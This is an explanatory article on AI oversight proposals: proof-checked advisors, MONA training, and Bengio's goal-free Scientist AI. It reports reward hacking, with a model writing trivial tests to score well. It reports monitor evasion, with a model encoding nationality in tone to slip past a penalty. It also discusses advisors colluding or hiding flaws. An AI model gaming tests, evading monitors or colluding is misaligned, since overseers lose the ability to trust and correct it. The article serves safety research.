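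Checking 5,600 lines of definitions is far easier than checking 250,000 lines of supporting code, so this kind of advice reduces the human's work. Outside mathematics, writing the statement may be the hard part. To ask whether a program ever sends customer data to an outsider, someone has to define "customer data" and "outsider" precisely. Nobody knows how to express a broader claim, such as "this plan will be good for us", in Lean.

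### Harm and shared goals

Wyeth hopes to extend the approach beyond formal proofs, and critics of his plan focused on that step. One doubted that anyone could prove advice harmless, because harm depends on human values. In the critic's view, the shortest complete description of those values might be the human genome, which is nearly a gigabyte.

Wyeth replied that the proof only has to show that the principal will do at least as well on average by the principal's own standards, without describing anyone's values. In the gambles, for example, seven winners out of ten justify playing for any prize, provided the person knows how much they want it compared with the sure payment. The idea would be harder to apply to Dai's game full of artificial creatures, where the player has no settled view of what would count as harm.

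 Wyeth also accepted that researchers still have to do most of the mathematics, including designing the protocol.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, worried that the advisors might work together. Wyeth had considered that a weaker advisor might make a deal with a stronger one, for example by recommending a protocol with a hidden flaw. Byrnes pointed out that they wouldn't need a deal if they all had the same bad goal. Wyeth thought this very unlikely because each advisor would come from a separate training run. He also wouldn't let the advisors send one another messages, and compared the advisors to prisoners in small dark rooms who receive theorems and pass back proofs.

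Training the advisors separately offers less protection than it seems to, because developers would probably use similar data and methods for each. Shi and colleagues found that even models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. Models that share mistakes don't necessarily share goals, but the overlap is a reason not to treat the advisors as independent.

### Whether an imitation can keep learning

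Byrnes objected mainly to the imitation step. He accepted that a model can learn to imitate what a person knows at one moment, but doubted that it could imitate how a person works out new things over weeks or months. If it can't, each new principal lacks the ability that makes people useful for unfamiliar problems.

He illustrated this with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Suppose developers stop its training at grandmaster strength, an Elo rating of 2500, and show another model how it improved from 0 to 2500. Byrnes felt sure that the second model couldn't continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human, without any further training of its own. Wyeth agreed about existing methods, but thought a future imitation learner could do it if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero does.

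Developers could add a separate learning system to the imitation, but Byrnes thought this would undermine the reason for using imitation. Wyeth relies on an argument by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter that imitating people is probably safe. That argument no longer applies once something else is also changing the model. Byrnes gave the example of an AI trained to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind.

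Wyeth answered that he wanted a model that imitates people faithfully for longer, including the way they learn, and didn't want to add a different goal. He expected this to face much the same technical obstacles as lasting learning in language models generally. This is possible, but the plan needs faithful imitation to be achieved before other methods produce dangerous systems, and Wyeth conceded that it might not be. He thought most of the plan could go ahead without imitation, though perhaps only up to a certain level of ability.

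### How much the advisor has already worked out

Wyeth later added a note saying he doubted the proposal was workable. One reason was that nobody can easily limit how much computation goes into a language model's answer. A model may take only a second to respond, but it can draw on an enormous amount of computation from its training.

This undermines the gamble worth $7.50, which depends on knowing that the advisor couldn't have unscrambled the harder numbers. If training had given it a shortcut for doing so, the advisor could show the five easy winners only when all the others lose, and the game would be worth $5. Developers also have trouble telling whether an advisor is only slightly smarter than its principal. Wyeth considered overshooting more dangerous than undershooting, and Byrnes noted that a system that keeps learning could become more capable after it passes its tests.

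The doubt matters less for proof-only advice. A valid proof is valid no matter how much the advisor knows, and so is the argument for playing when seven numbers win. But the advisor's silence becomes harder to interpret. Wyeth still thinks the proposal is a useful simplification of the problem on which researchers can make theoretical progress.

### Learning only plans the overseer can follow

Developers could instead limit which plans an AI system learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation $s_t$ learns to choose the action $a_t$ that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards:

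$$r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\, r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + \dots$$

MONA drops all the future rewards and adds the overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

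Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 1 point whether they are thorough or very easy, and the program then earns up to 1 point, in proportion to the share of tests it passes. If the program would pass 60% of thorough tests and all of the easy ones, ordinary training favours easy tests, which earn a total of 2 points, over thorough tests, which earn 1.6. Under MONA both kinds of test earn 1 point, so the agent has no incentive to write easy ones.

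Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and it scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the good ones.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model hid the information in its tone, which the monitor didn't detect. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on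 nationality.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten text, the agent learned to steer that copy through tone, and the cheating came back.

MONA also doesn't help when a single step can fool the overseer. An agent can still earn approval by telling people what they want to hear or by making a bad plan sound good. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. Another drawback is that an agent trained this way would be unlikely to learn anything like AlphaGo's move 37.

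Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring. That advice is now somewhat dated, since newer models are becoming harder to monitor. But apart from a simple grid world, their experiments had only two steps, so we can't tell from them how well MONA would work on a task that takes an agent all day.

### Predictors without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes an advisor with no goals. This *Scientist AI* would estimate how likely statements are to be true and leave people to decide what to do. It could help with research, or act as a guardrail by estimating the risk of an action before an AI agent takes it.

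Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal argument that such a system could be safe. It relies on two unusual features of the training:

- *Contextualisation* separates facts from claims. If an article says that a drug works, the training data records that the article said so, and the system has to estimate separately whether the drug works.
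- *Consequence invariance* means that nothing in training depends on what happens after people receive a prediction. The system can predict the effects of its answers, but it never earns a reward for causing them.

Contextualisation is aimed at the problem of the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe instead of what the system knows. Someone could ask both "Would an expert call this safe?" and "Is this safe?" and get different answers. Bengio and colleagues say this solves only part of the problem, because the system might know things it can't express as statements.

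Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of possible predictors that do equally well on the training objective. $C$ is the most that training could multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

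Those numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. Critics can reasonably worry that training might still favour dangerous predictors through some accidental connection, since the theorem doesn't rule this out.

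The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An honest predictor that knew only the physics of early 1954 might have underestimated Castle Bravo as well, although a good one would have given a wider range. People could also misuse the predictor or build a dangerous agent on top of it.

So far the evidence is almost entirely theoretical. The 2026 argument includes a list of what contextualisation must achieve but no complete method for achieving it. Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation to build the system, in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the original proposal, a non-technical overview, and an experiment in which existing language models detected changes that researchers had made to the models' internal activity. None of these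 includes results from a trained Scientist AI.
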